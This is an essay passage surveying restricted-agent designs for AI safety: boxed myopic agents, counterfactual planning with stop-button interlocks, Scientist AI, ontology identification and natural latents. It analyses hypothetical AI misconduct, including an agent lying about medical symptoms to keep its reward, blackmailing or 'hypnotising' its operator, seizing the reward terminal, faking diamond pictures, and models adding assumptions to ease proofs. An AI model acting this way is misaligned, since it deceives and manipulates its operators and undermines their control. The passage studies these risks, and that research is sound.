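The theorem assumes that the agent's set of models includes the true one and its set of possible mentors includes the real one. To satisfy this, the agent has to consider simulations of the entire world, which makes the design impossible to run. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable" and hope that practical systems can borrow its safety features, much as AlphaZero came after minimax, the idealised rule for playing games against a perfect opponent. Making the agent safer with a harsher memory penalty would probably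 also slow its learning. The bound on the mentor's involvement is inversely proportional to the initial weight of the true model, and a harsher penalty reduces that weight if the true model needs many cells.

### Manipulating the operator

The operator can only reward what seems good before the door opens, so the agent has an incentive to be convincing, but to be correct only where the operator can tell the difference. One reader of the proposal imagined asking the agent whether certain symptoms need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, the operator will hurry out and the agent will get no reward for the rest of the episode, so it answers no. One of the designers conceded that the agent can only do tasks that an operator can judge without leaving the room.

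Cohen and colleagues don't consider deception of this kind dangerous, because an agent with no outside goals gives people time to discover that an answer was wrong and try again. People could ask for a solution in one episode and for the best argument that it will fail in the next, and they would become better judges with each round. Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward, and it would have no reason to call the damage off later. But it would need the operator to carry out the threat, and the operator can prevent that by leaving the room and doing nothing.

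The same reader objected that, since the answer and the rebuttal are both optimised to sound good, people would have to ask for a rebuttal of the rebuttal, and so on through an exponentially growing tree of arguments. The reader also put the probability above 0.9 that, given long enough episodes and answers, the best way to earn reward would be something like hypnosis. For instance, the agent might convince the operator of a worldview in which the agent deserves the maximum reward, and the operator might then go home and spread that view.

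The designer replied that few people with an unusual conviction can take over the world, and that the agent gains nothing by making the operator one of them. A second operator could also watch the first for signs of hypnosis and end the episode. The reader answered that a persuasive bad idea could do lasting harm without anyone intending it, and that each time the design is patched and rerun, the agent gets another chance to find a catastrophic form of persuasion.

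As the designer says, the theorem removes any reason for the agent to aim at outside effects, but it does not rule out side effects. A converted operator would be one, since the incentive behind the conversion exists entirely inside the room. How bad such effects could be depends on human psychology, which the theorem does not cover.

Cohen and colleagues describe two variants meant to produce correct answers. In one, two agents in the room argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens early. This variant relies on manipulation being harder to carry out than to expose.

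In the other variant, which has no reward, the operator reads a description of some event at the end of an episode and enters a probability c that it will happen. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of a score, which is log c if the event happens and log(1 − c) if it does not. Entering 0.9 gives a score of about −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it does not, so the agent does best by leaving the operator with accurate beliefs. The agent also predicts a record of which events came true, but treats the record as something its actions cannot change, so it has no incentive to rig the results. The room is still necessary because an unconfined agent would have an incentive to replace the operator with someone better at prediction.

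### Counterfactual planning

In that last variant, the agent plans with a deliberately inaccurate model. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) generalizes this method to agents that operate in the open. The agent acts in a learning world, where it records observations that a learning system uses to estimate how actions change the environment. It plans in a planning world, a model that combines these estimates with alterations chosen by the designers. At each step, the agent finds the action that would be best in the planning world and performs it in the learning world.

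One of the simplest changes is to end the planning world after N steps, while the agent itself carries on indefinitely. The agent then never starts anything that would take more than N steps to produce a benefit. This horizon moves forward with each step the agent takes, unlike the end of an episode in the sealed room.

Holtman's main example is a terminal through which people can send the agent an improved reward function. Suppose the current function rewards each new paperclip. An ordinary planner would use the terminal to enter a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000 at the next step, rather than make 10 paperclips now and at most 10 more at the next step. The reward is so large that the planner would fight the staff for control of the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning.

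In the altered planning world, the reward function in force when the agent plans applies to every future step. Entering a new function would earn the agent no reward there, so it makes paperclips. If people do send a new function, the agent uses it in its next planning world and follows it from then on.

The general method is to delete or redirect an arrow on every path in the planning world that runs from a decision through a given variable to the agent's utility. Holtman calls the result indifference to the variable, meaning that replacing the variable with any other random quantity would leave the agent's expected utility unchanged. This condition is stronger than the indifference defined earlier, which removed only the direct arrow to utility. By the causal criterion, the agent then has no reason to control the variable.

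The recipe also works on the chess program that could play at once or acquire more computing power. The designers cut the arrow from computing power to the result, so the extra power does not help the program win in the planning world. The program then assigns the same values as the ignorant planner, 0.54 to acquiring power and 0.60 to playing at once, so it plays at once.

Unlike the ignorant planner, this program has a model in which computers help. It can also keep learning safely, because the cut keeps anything it learns about computing power out of its plans. This protection works only if the learned model has a variable for computing power and the designers can find it. If the model instead has the clock as the cause of the better play, there is no arrow from computing power to cut, and the value of acquiring rises back to 0.81.

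### Where altered planning can fail

Holtman uses the same method for three safety interlocks: an emergency stop button, a limit on the agent's running time, and an automatic stop if the agent's expected utility exceeds a set maximum, which might be a sign of sudden growth in power. None of them has any effect in the planning world. The agent may predict that someone will press the button, but in its plans it goes on acting afterwards, so it has no direct reason to keep people from pressing it.

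Holtman distinguishes the imagined agent in the planning world, which maximises the reward function, from the real agent, which maximises a function only in the trivial sense of Shah's construction. He argues that people conflate the two when they object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that the interlocks reduce its reward and would remove them.

Indirect incentives to interfere with the stop button or terminal remain. An agent that wants paperclips might consider threatening people until they help make some. The threat would work better if nobody could reach the stop button, even in a planning world where the button does not stop the agent. The agent is also indifferent only to the signal from its terminal, so it might still want the terminal for scrap metal. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper metal nearby.

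The planning world also contains models of real people, but their terminal does not work. In simulations from Holtman's earlier research, they ended up physically attacking the agent, and an agent that expects an attack may prepare for one in reality. The learning system may also make errors, and random exploration may accidentally damage an interlock. Holtman concludes that no technique can provably reduce the risk to zero, and recommends several independent safeguards.

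How much usefulness an agent loses depends on what the designers remove. Removing all the utility from the planning world makes the agent indifferent to everything, and so useless. Smaller changes leave it competent except where the change matters. For example, an agent that plans as if its stop button did nothing has no reason to leave its work in a safe state before someone presses the button.

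### Planning in a human's ontology

Counterfactual planning requires designers to decide which parts of a model to alter. In a proposal from value learning research, the system instead observes what a person sees and does, and infers the ontology and utility function that best explain this behaviour. It then searches for the policy with the highest expected utility according to both. It does not use its own, possibly better, model of the world to score plans.

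Such a system can be useful because searching for a plan is often much harder than checking one. Suppose a puzzle has 100 statements, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that the answers must satisfy together. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A person could check a proposed solution in a few minutes but might never find one. The system can find one, and the person's own ontology predicts that it will work.

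The system gains nothing from predicting better than the person. For example, a plan might use nanotechnology that the person knows nothing about. According to the person's ontology, the technology does nothing, so the plan appears to have almost no effect. The system would therefore never choose the plan for its real benefits, however large. It also wouldn't reject a plan because of real harm that the person's ontology can't represent. Intensive search makes this worse, since the top-ranked plan may be good or may only look good because the person's model is wrong about it.

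This restriction keeps an agent within human understanding, but not necessarily within a task. Most chess players know that a faster computer plays better. A system that planned with the players' ontology would value acquiring computing power at 0.81 if its utility function counted only wins. It would decline to acquire that power only if it had also learned that the players object to taking other people's computers, so its safety in this case comes from the utility function.

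This approach depends on inferring the ontology and the utility function correctly, and behaviour alone may not determine them. Suppose a person controlling the robot vacuum cleaner from earlier presses "suck" on a square that the sensor reports as clean. The person may believe that the sensor is unreliable (ontology), may like the noise (utility function), or may have pressed the wrong button (human error). Many combinations of ontology, utility function and error model would fit the same behaviour. Without a good theory of how people think, the system might not even consider the true combination.

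A critic of the proposal argued that it works well only if people can model the world as well as the system does. Such people, the critic said, could probably also plan as well as the system, so a machine that simply imitated them would be enough. The puzzle shows that this goes too far, because people may understand a problem completely and still be unable to solve it. The objection is probably fair for science and engineering, where much of a more capable system's advantage would lie in its predictions. The proposer later favoured looking for a version that would take account of the machine's predictions without using its internal concepts.

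### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions without pursuing a goal. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, the same year to develop it. The system has a world model that generates theories to explain its data, and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. Neither part is designed to act in the world or to please people.

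Both parts keep track of uncertainty. Suppose a treatment will work with probability 0.9 under one theory and 0.2 under a rival theory, and the theories themselves have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The overall probability that the treatment will work is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The system does not have to commit to the more probable theory, unlike the boxed agent, which plans with its single most probable model.

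This design does not limit the ontology, and the system can describe computers, operators and itself. If asked about the chess program, it would estimate a 0.60 probability of winning by playing at once and a 0.81 probability by acquiring computing power first, but it would not take either action. However, a short program that asked about every available action and carried out the one with the highest probability would behave exactly like the indifferent planner and acquire computing power first. The predictor itself has no goal, but anyone who connects it to actuators can supply one. Bengio and colleagues also want to use the predictor as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's proposed action might do, so that people can block the action if the estimate is too high.

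Predictions can have effects even if nobody builds an agent around them. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause its customers to withdraw their money. If training rewarded accuracy on forecasts that people had read, it could favour forecasts that make themselves come true. One way to avoid this is to use a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Holtman constructs one with the same two-world method he uses for his agents.

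The safety case is about an ideal predictor, and it assumes that training produces something close to one. A system that had acquired its own preferences could answer nearly every question honestly but slant the few answers that mattered to it. Designs that restrict an agent's ontology face a similar problem, but they at least limit what its preferences could be about or what it could do to satisfy them.

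### The designs compared

The last column shows what each design would do about computing power in the chess example, assuming that it works as intended.

| Design | Restriction | Support | Main assumption | Cost | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed Myopic AI | Confinement to a room and an episode | Theorem about the long run | Accurate models with outside ambitions need more memory | Answers need only convince the operator; impossible to run as specified | Cannot acquire it during the game |
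| Counterfactual planning | Altered model for planning | Proof for the altered model; informal argument for the real world | Designers can find the right variables in a learned model | Poor plans wherever the alteration matters | Values acquiring at 0.54 and plays |
| Planning in a human's ontology | Ignorance of whatever the person's ontology omits | Informal argument | Behaviour reveals the person's ontology and values | No benefit from better predictions | Values acquiring at 0.81 unless the person objects |
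| Scientist AI | No goals or actions; unrestricted model | Argument about an ideal predictor | Training produces a predictor without preferences | People must choose and act for themselves | Reports 0.60 and 0.81 and does neither |

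## Why some ontologies are easier to specify than others

Most of these designs need someone to write a description of the world, or to find the right variables in a description that a machine has learned. Two commenters on Shah's essay eventually agreed that this might be about as hard as specifying the right objective. Both tasks are easy for chess. The rules define every position and every legal move, and no later discovery could show that a bishop is made of something else. The objective, winning, refers only to those positions.

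"Make as much diamond as possible" is a short objective, but diamonds existed before anyone described them, so an agent has to find them in a model it has learned through its sensors. Its designers may not know what that model will look like. Ontology identification is the problem of finding, in an agent's own model, the things its designers' goal refers to.

### The diamond maximiser

The standard example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. An agent is supposed to turn as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond, which its designers measure by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. This goal is much clearer than one such as human happiness. The agent also has unlimited computing power, a processor separate from the rest of the world, and no rivals like itself, so the designers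 only have to connect the goal to the agent's model.

The designers might start with AIXI, the idealised agent from the chessboard example, which models the world with programs and chooses actions for their expected reward. To make it maximise diamonds instead, they would have to read the amount of diamond off each program. They know what a program's output means because it has to match the data from AIXI's webcam, but the calculations that produce the output could be almost anything. One program might model every atom in an unknown format. In Arbital's most extreme example, a program predicts the webcam data by simulating another universe, where an advanced civilisation evolves and works out what the webcam will show. To count diamonds, the designers would have to find that civilisation, decode its thoughts, and hope it had already estimated how much diamond there is in AIXI's world.

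The designers could instead have AIXI maximise pictures of diamonds, since they do understand the webcam data. But AIXI could then do better by taking control of the webcam and showing itself pictures of diamonds than by making real ones.

Programmers could also avoid unreadable programs by allowing only models in a format of their own. Arbital calls one such agent AIXI-atomic. It considers only universes made of classical atoms, as physicists might have imagined them around 1900. Each atom has a type, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bound to. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms, so every future the agent considers contains a definite amount of diamond. To keep the example simple, Arbital also assumes that the agent knows how to convert simulated light into webcam data and that its physics reproduces everything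 the programmers have observed so far.

Our universe is quantum-mechanical, however, so none of the agent's models represents it directly. When experiments reveal quantum effects, the simplest explanation the agent can form is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates a quantum world and controls the webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside this computer. The resulting behavior isn't clear, but there is little reason to expect the agent to make real diamonds. Its predictions could remain accurate throughout, so they would not reveal the mistake.

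Programmers today could write quantum mechanics into the ontology, but people have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may yet discover something more fundamental. Arbital also predicts that a realistic agent would run into trouble long before it discovered new physics. Such an agent would think in terms of wings when designing an aeroplane and atoms when doing chemistry, rather than track every atom, and it would switch to more efficient representations whenever it found them. Its learned model would have no part labelled "carbon atom". Programmers might show it graphite and diamonds and note which internal variables respond, but their notes would be out of date as soon as the system reorganised its model.

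One possible remedy is a modelling language that can express any world but still lets people find particular things in the model. In a network of causes and effects, for instance, a program could search for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Or it could search for things that fit a description of carbon, with six each of three kinds of smaller thing, joined to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The program could repeat the search each time the model changed. If the search found several candidates, the agent could ask its programmers which one they meant, although it would need a reliable way to identify its programmers. The search would fail if the best network simulated some other program, because the diamonds would again be hidden inside that program.

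A commenter on the entry thought the diamond example was misleading. Because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write out a model of the world by hand, which the commenter thought would fail even for diamonds. The commenter argued that a system that had learned from experience what a word refers to could use the same kind of learning to keep up with new physics, but accepted that getting an agent to care about things in the real world is a problem. That seems right, because even if learning keeps a concept up to date, as it may, the system still has to learn about diamonds and not about pictures of them.

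The diamond maximiser example may also make restricted agents look harder to build than they are. A diamond maximiser values diamonds everywhere, so its ontology has to cover the universe. The controller of a press that makes synthetic diamonds might need to represent only the temperature, the pressure, the time and the weight of the finished stones. Engineers can describe these without knowing what, if anything, quarks are made of.

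### From closed domains to open ones

A domain is not closed if its description leaves out things that affect the result, even if the description is adequate for the task. The table orders domains from nearly closed to almost completely open. In all of them, the agent's own computing power is an outside variable that affects the result, as it was for the chess program.

| Domain | Inside variables | Other outside variables that matter | Could a designer list them? |
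|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Positions, legal moves | The opponent's habits and concentration | Yes |
| Formal proof | Statements, rules of inference, steps so far | Faults in the proof checker; whether the formal statement has the intended meaning | Yes |
| Circuit design | Components, connections, signals | Heat, interference, variation in manufacture | Mostly |
| Protein design | Amino acid sequence, folded shape | Other molecules in the body, immune reactions | The main kinds, but not every case |
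| Running a factory | Machines, stock, orders | Workers' health, suppliers, customers, competitors, the law | Only in part |
| Human welfare | Whatever makes lives go well | Almost anything left out | No |

Formal proof is nearly as closed as chess. A proof-checking program confirms that every step follows from the rules, but it can't check whether the formal statement expresses what a mathematician meant. In 2026 a researcher used language models to write a machine-checked proof of a theorem about natural latents, an idea explained below, without having studied the details of the proof. One reader warned that the models might have proved something other than the intended theorem. Another reader had independently written a formal version of the theorem and got the proof to work for that version too, which is good evidence that the models proved the right theorem. This reader still thought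 the general concern was justified, having seen AI systems add assumptions that made their task easier.

Circuit simulators describe voltages and currents, but real chips also heat up, their wires interfere with each other, and no two chips are exactly alike. Engineers know about these effects and can test a design at the extremes of each. An automated search through millions of layouts might still find one that looks good only because the simulator leaves out some smaller effect.

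The size of a state space is a poor guide to how hard an ontology is to specify. A protein chain of 100 amino acids, each one of the 20 standard kinds, has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰, yet one sentence can describe them all. The transition function is hard to specify because what a protein does in the body depends on thousands of other molecules.

In a factory, some of the missing variables describe people, who react to the plan. If the planner's model includes output and working hours but not fatigue, the planner may choose a schedule that exhausts the workers, some of whom then leave, and output falls. The designers can add fatigue to the model, then recruitment, then the factory's reputation in the town. It is hard to say where they should stop, and an agent that models all of this is no longer very restricted.

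To choose the inside variables for human welfare, designers must first decide what matters in a life, which is most of what they would need to know to write the objective. The commenters' claim is therefore about right for human welfare, though it is clearly wrong for chess. For circuits and proteins, designers need a lot of science to write the ontology, but they can do much of the work without settling what people value.

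### Translating a goal into a learned ontology

If nobody can write the ontology of an open domain, a machine could learn one and translate the human goal into it. The value learning proposal in which a system plans with a person's own ontology also had a more ambitious version of this kind. The machine first infers the person's utility function U_H. It then uses a map f, which takes each history h in the machine's ontology to the history that best represents it in the person's ontology, or to a probability distribution over such histories. Finally, it plans with the translated utility function

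U_M(h) = E[U_H(f(h))].

This machine could use predictions that the person could not, such as those about nanotechnology. Its proposer was nevertheless pessimistic, because the map would have to be correct on nearly every history. The machine searches for the history with the highest translated utility, so if even one terrible history looks excellent after translation, the machine may choose it.

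Suppose the map makes such a mistake on one history in a million. People who tested it on a few thousand ordinary cases would probably miss it. But a planner that compared ten million histories would encounter about ten such mistakes, and they would be among its highest-scoring options.

The map must also handle abstract concepts, such as the proposer's example of human autonomy, which should be low in every history where the machine manipulates people. Chemists can say what makes something a diamond, but autonomy depends partly on what people value, and it may not match any variable that is useful for prediction. One commenter doubted that autonomy has a simple definition in any reasonable ontology. The commenter thought a system that could predict human judgements about unfamiliar situations would get autonomy right along with everything else, and a system that couldn't would be of little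 use. The proposer largely agreed but still thought a few researchers might, within a few years, produce useful models for concrete goals such as making diamonds.

A fixed state space makes the map much easier to check. The vacuum cleaner has 10,240 states, so a program could compare the machine's count of clean squares with the correct count in every state, which nobody could do for a factory. Since the utility function adds up these counts over time, a map that is correct for every state is also correct for every history.

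### Whether a machine could extend human concepts by itself

Some alignment researchers have argued informally that a system for finding human concepts in a learned model could not be both safe and useful if it were trained only on cases that people already understand.

Their main example is a diamond in a vault. One program, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's cameras will show if the vault's machinery carries out a given plan. A second program, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer whether the diamond will still be there. People supply the correct answers for a set of easy cases. The researchers require that the reporter never answer yes when the diamond will be gone, although it may answer no when the diamond will still be there. It must also answer yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

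These requirements are stronger than they look, because a method that has to extend a concept only slightly could end up extending it perfectly. Designers could add the new case to the easy set, train another predictor, find another reporter and repeat. If none of the reporters ever gives a false yes, neither does a combined reporter that answers yes whenever any of them does. If designers can also always find a predictor whose calculations are useful for the next step, they can continue until they have covered every case.

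The researchers find this hard to believe, because people extend their concepts to suit their purposes. A surgical robot might, for example, turn a pet dog into its mirror image. All the organs would work, but the dog would starve, because its molecules would have the wrong handedness to digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. To know that mirroring affects whether the dog is "healthy" but not whether the diamond is "in the vault", a system would need to know what people want from dogs and from diamonds. The labelled cases contain only factual questions, so it is unclear where that knowledge would come from.

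Arbital describes a similar difficulty with carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Whether it counts towards the amount of diamond depends on what the person who wanted diamonds cares about. The entry compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, when the real question is how much we should care about chimpanzees.

The researchers had no formal proof of impossibility and acknowledged that the argument might be wrong. Readers found several weaknesses. One reader considered a reporter that decides whether an essay in Hungarian is about astrology, but at first only handles essays below a certain length. Each new version could delete one more blank space from the end of an essay and then consult the original reporter. Each version would handle more essays than the last without getting better at recognising astrology. The researchers accepted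 that they might need to require progress on some share of the remaining cases, not just on one.

Another reader thought the surprising result came mainly from the assumption that designers can always find a useful predictor. Without it, the process might stop well short of the hard cases. Small errors would also accumulate. If each addition has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong, the chance of making about 524,000 additions without a mistake is less than 10⁻²²². The researchers agreed that their demand for perfect accuracy was probably too strict.

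Another suggestion was to let the reporter answer "ambiguous". A planner told to protect the diamond could then choose among plans that clearly protect it, and nobody would have to decide whether diamond dust still counts as a diamond. This seems to work well for diamonds, but it helps less with the dog, which might appear clearly healthy to anyone who didn't know about the handedness of molecules.

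The objections weaken the argument against modest extensions of a concept. The argument is more convincing about unlimited extension, which does seem to require knowledge of human values. An agent working on human welfare might need to extend its concepts almost that far. The designers of a restricted agent can limit how far its concepts must extend by choosing which variables to describe, as long as the agent's actions do not create situations that the description fails to distinguish.

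### Natural latents

The natural abstraction hypothesis offers a more hopeful view: many different minds in the same environment tend to arrive at roughly the same concepts. If this is true, a learned model should already contain most of the concepts that designers need. As evidence, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) notes that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have identified the likely meanings before they heard it. Neural networks also seem to contain many interpretable concepts, and different networks appear to develop similar internal representations.

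Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know when a translation between two sets of concepts is guaranteed to exist. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with a latent variable, meaning a quantity that the agent does not observe directly. Alice's is Λ_A and Bob's is Λ_B. The theorem uses three conditions:

- Agreement: Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
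- Mediation: once an agent knows its own latent variable, X₁ gives it no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ_A, and so is X₂ alone.

Suppose agreement holds and both latent variables satisfy mediation. Then Alice can be sure that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, whichever latent variable Bob uses, if and only if Λ_A also satisfies redundancy. A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is called natural.

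Temperature is a good example. Suppose we have two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from the detailed state of either region, and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about one region from the motion of the molecules in the other. By mediation, Bob's latent variable has to account for everything the two regions have in common. This includes the temperature, so Bob's variable must determine it, even if Bob has no concept of temperature.

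To see why redundancy is necessary, suppose Bob uses X₁ as his latent variable. This satisfies mediation, because once someone knows X₁, observing it again tells them nothing more about X₂. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₂ as well.

The theorem also has an approximate form. If mediation holds to within ε_m bits and redundancy to within ε_r bits, Bob's variable determines Alice's to within ε_m + 2ε_r bits. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The redundant variable is the side that came up more often in the first batch. The second batch nearly always has the same majority side, so the average uncertainty, ε_r, is only 0.058 bits. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_m is zero, and the bias determines the majority side to within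 about 0.12 bits.

Some pairs of observations have no useful natural latent variable. Even where one exists, the theorem guarantees a translation but doesn't provide a way to find it. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which variables. The theorem also requires both agents to make the same predictions, which is demanding because people often use a more capable system for its better predictions.

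Two agents can make nearly the same predictions and still have very different natural latent variables, as *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows with two strings of a million bits. Alice is almost sure that the second string is a copy of the first, and Bob is almost sure that the strings are independent, but each gives the other's theory a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits. Yet the whole string is a natural latent variable for Alice, to within about a billionth of a bit, while for Bob a variable with no information is natural to the same accuracy. Constructing the variables differently brings their implications about the strings to within about 100 bits of each other, but the general version of this repair has a weak error bound that gets worse as the number of observed variables grows.

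One reader didn't think the original result was a defect, because a single decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up a system. That is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it is a problem for designers who want a concept to stay the same when new evidence arrives.

The hypothesis may also hold for some concepts and not for others. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* gives a probability of perhaps 10–20% that it basically fails, in the way that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects. In the worst case, a faithful translation of a human concept might be too long to fit in the AI system. A sceptic replied that they would not be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons in an AI system, but expected less overlap for concepts about actions, and least for concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. The sceptic put human values in this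 last group, along with "easy to understand", because what is easy depends on who is trying to understand it.

Another commenter objected that a system that predicts people will need some representation of their values, since values influence behaviour. Similarly, knowing the correct answer to a maths problem helps you predict the mistakes students will make. This is plausible, but as the commenter recognised, a system can represent human values without sharing them.

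Designers of restricted agents mostly need concepts that are easier to specify. In counterfactual planning, for example, they have to find the variable for computing power in a learned model so that they can cut its effect on the agent's plans. Computing power is a physical quantity that leaves many separate traces, such as speed and electricity use, so it is probably closer to temperature than to autonomy in how easily it can be specified.

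### World models for safety proofs

People can write a world model themselves, with help from machines, instead of searching a learned model for human concepts. They can then prove that an AI system is safe according to that model. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework combines the world model with a specification of what counts as safe and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification.

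Dalrymple also led Safeguarded AI, a programme with similar aims at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. ARIA (2025) put the programme's budget at £59 million. Under ARIA's published plan, one group would build a language and platform for world models, safety specifications and proofs. A second would use advanced AI to help experts model real systems, and a third would work on applications. The programme was meant to produce a "gatekeeper", an AI system that identifies and reduces the risks of other AI agents.

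ARIA said the theorists' task included finding ways to "soundly over approximate" a domain, which means writing a model that allows for everything the real system might do, and possibly some things it can't. For example, a model of a chip might let the temperature take any value from 0 to 70 degrees without trying to predict it. If engineers prove a design works across the whole range, they don't need to model the weather or the building's air conditioning. The model also gives a planner no information about how to influence the temperature.

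This is a good way to deal with outside variables that designers know about, such as temperature. But they still have to decide what range to allow, and a proof about the model will not reveal a variable they have forgotten. Wide ranges also make a model less useful. If a model of a factory allowed any supplier to fail at any time, few production plans would pass.

In November 2025 ARIA abandoned the second phase of its machine learning work shortly before applications were due to close. ARIA (2025) said it would probably not have funded any of the teams because it now expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive soon without a dedicated effort. The programme moved its resources to the modelling and proof tools. In 2026 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. In a revised thesis, the new programme director, Nora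 Ammann, recalls the original aim of using advanced AI in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*).

The change of plan reflects a forecast that AI will soon be able to help write world models. It leaves open whether anyone can write an adequate one for an open domain, even with that help. Microelectronics is a sensible place to start because people designed the systems and have already described much of how they work. The same is true of much of cybersecurity, but that domain also includes attackers, who have good reason to look for whatever the model leaves out.

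## What happens when the fixed ontology is wrong

Designers can describe a world carefully and still get it wrong, and an agent that never revises its description can't correct the mistake. Peter de Blanc, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), wrote that an agent with a fixed ontology "is not a very powerful agent", so he studied agents that replace one ontology with another. He did not argue for this claim. Chess engines are an exception, but the claim is plausible for any agent that may have to discover things its designers didn't know.

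An agent that replaces its ontology may lose track of its goal. De Blanc imagined an agent that had learned classical physics and aimed to keep some region at a particular temperature, which it calculated from the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so the agent has no way to tell how good a state is. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. The diamond maximiser faces one when its learned model has no part labelled "carbon atom".

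An agent can avoid such crises if its utility depends only on what it observes, because its possible observations stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, which maximises a reward signal, works this way. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the agent may try to manipulate the signal, just as AIXI would fake its pictures of diamonds. He looked instead for a systematic way to translate a utility function from an old ontology into a new one.

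### Translating a goal into a new model

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, but it stays put if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the fourth cell has utility 1 and the others have utility 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

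Most people would say the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc thought it conceivable that the agent should stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than expected, but any other answer seemed wrong to him. He wanted a method that would find the sensible answer from the structure of the two models, without relying on the cells' names.

Each model consists of a matrix Tˣ for every action x, which gives the probability of each next cell given the current cell, and a matrix A, which gives the probability of each observation in each cell. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. A stochastic map φ translates each new cell into a probability distribution over old cells, and a second map, ψ, translates old cells into new ones.

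A good pair of maps lets either model simulate the other. To predict the effect of moving right in the new model, for example, the agent could translate its current cell into the old model, move right there, and translate the result back. De Blanc measured the error of such predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(i) · log(p(i)/q(i)),

where p is the correct distribution and q the approximation. The divergence is zero if the two are identical and infinite if q rules out something that p allows. His method chooses φ and ψ to minimise the total divergence over four kinds of comparison:

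- T₁ˣ with ψT₀ˣφ, for each action x;
- T₀ˣ with φT₁ˣψ, for each action x;
- A₁ with A₀φ;
- A₀ with A₁ψ.

The first matrix in each pair is the correct one. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in the terms for observations, which makes the matrices impossible to multiply, but de Blanc's description in words gives the comparisons above.)

De Blanc wrote a program that began with random maps and kept making small changes that reduced the total. It ended up in several different places, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

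| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The translated utility of a new cell is the average utility of the old cells that match it, weighted by φ. This utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, so the agent goes to the right end.

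The ends match because the agent can see them. In the new model, the agent is certain to see the right end from the fifth cell, and in the old model it can see that end only from the fourth. A map that never sent the fifth cell to the fourth would have infinite divergence.

The middle of the corridor doesn't translate as well. Moving right from the third of the five cells always leads to the fourth, but if the agent predicts this move by way of the old model, the fourth cell gets a probability of only about 0.36, while the fifth gets 0.50 and the third 0.14. Translating the third cell into the other model and back returns the same cell only 28% of the time, so De Blanc's observation that this round trip nearly recovers the starting point holds for the ends but not for the third cell.

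The example is an easy case because the agent can recognise its goal by sight. Suppose the goal had been the third of the four cells, which is both third from the left and second from the right. De Blanc's map would give the five new cells utilities of 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 0, so the agent would stand second from the right. The designers may have meant that or third from the left, and the original goal doesn't specify which.

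De Blanc called his method ad hoc and did not expect it to work for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. He suggested that programmers could write a utility function for one simple ontology and translate it into a family of others before turning the agent on. This might suit a restricted agent whose designers are unsure about a few details, such as the length of a corridor, but they would have to anticipate the kind of mistake they might make.

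### An agent that keeps four cells

Now suppose the agent never revises its model. It starts at the left end of the real corridor, which has five cells, but still believes there are four. Its moves in the real corridor always succeed.

If its model also rules out failed moves, the agent expects to see the right end after three moves to the right. It sees neither end. This observation has probability zero under the model, and Bayes' rule requires dividing by that probability, so the updated beliefs are undefined. Depending on how the programmers handled this error, the program might crash, ignore the observation, or start again with every cell equally likely.

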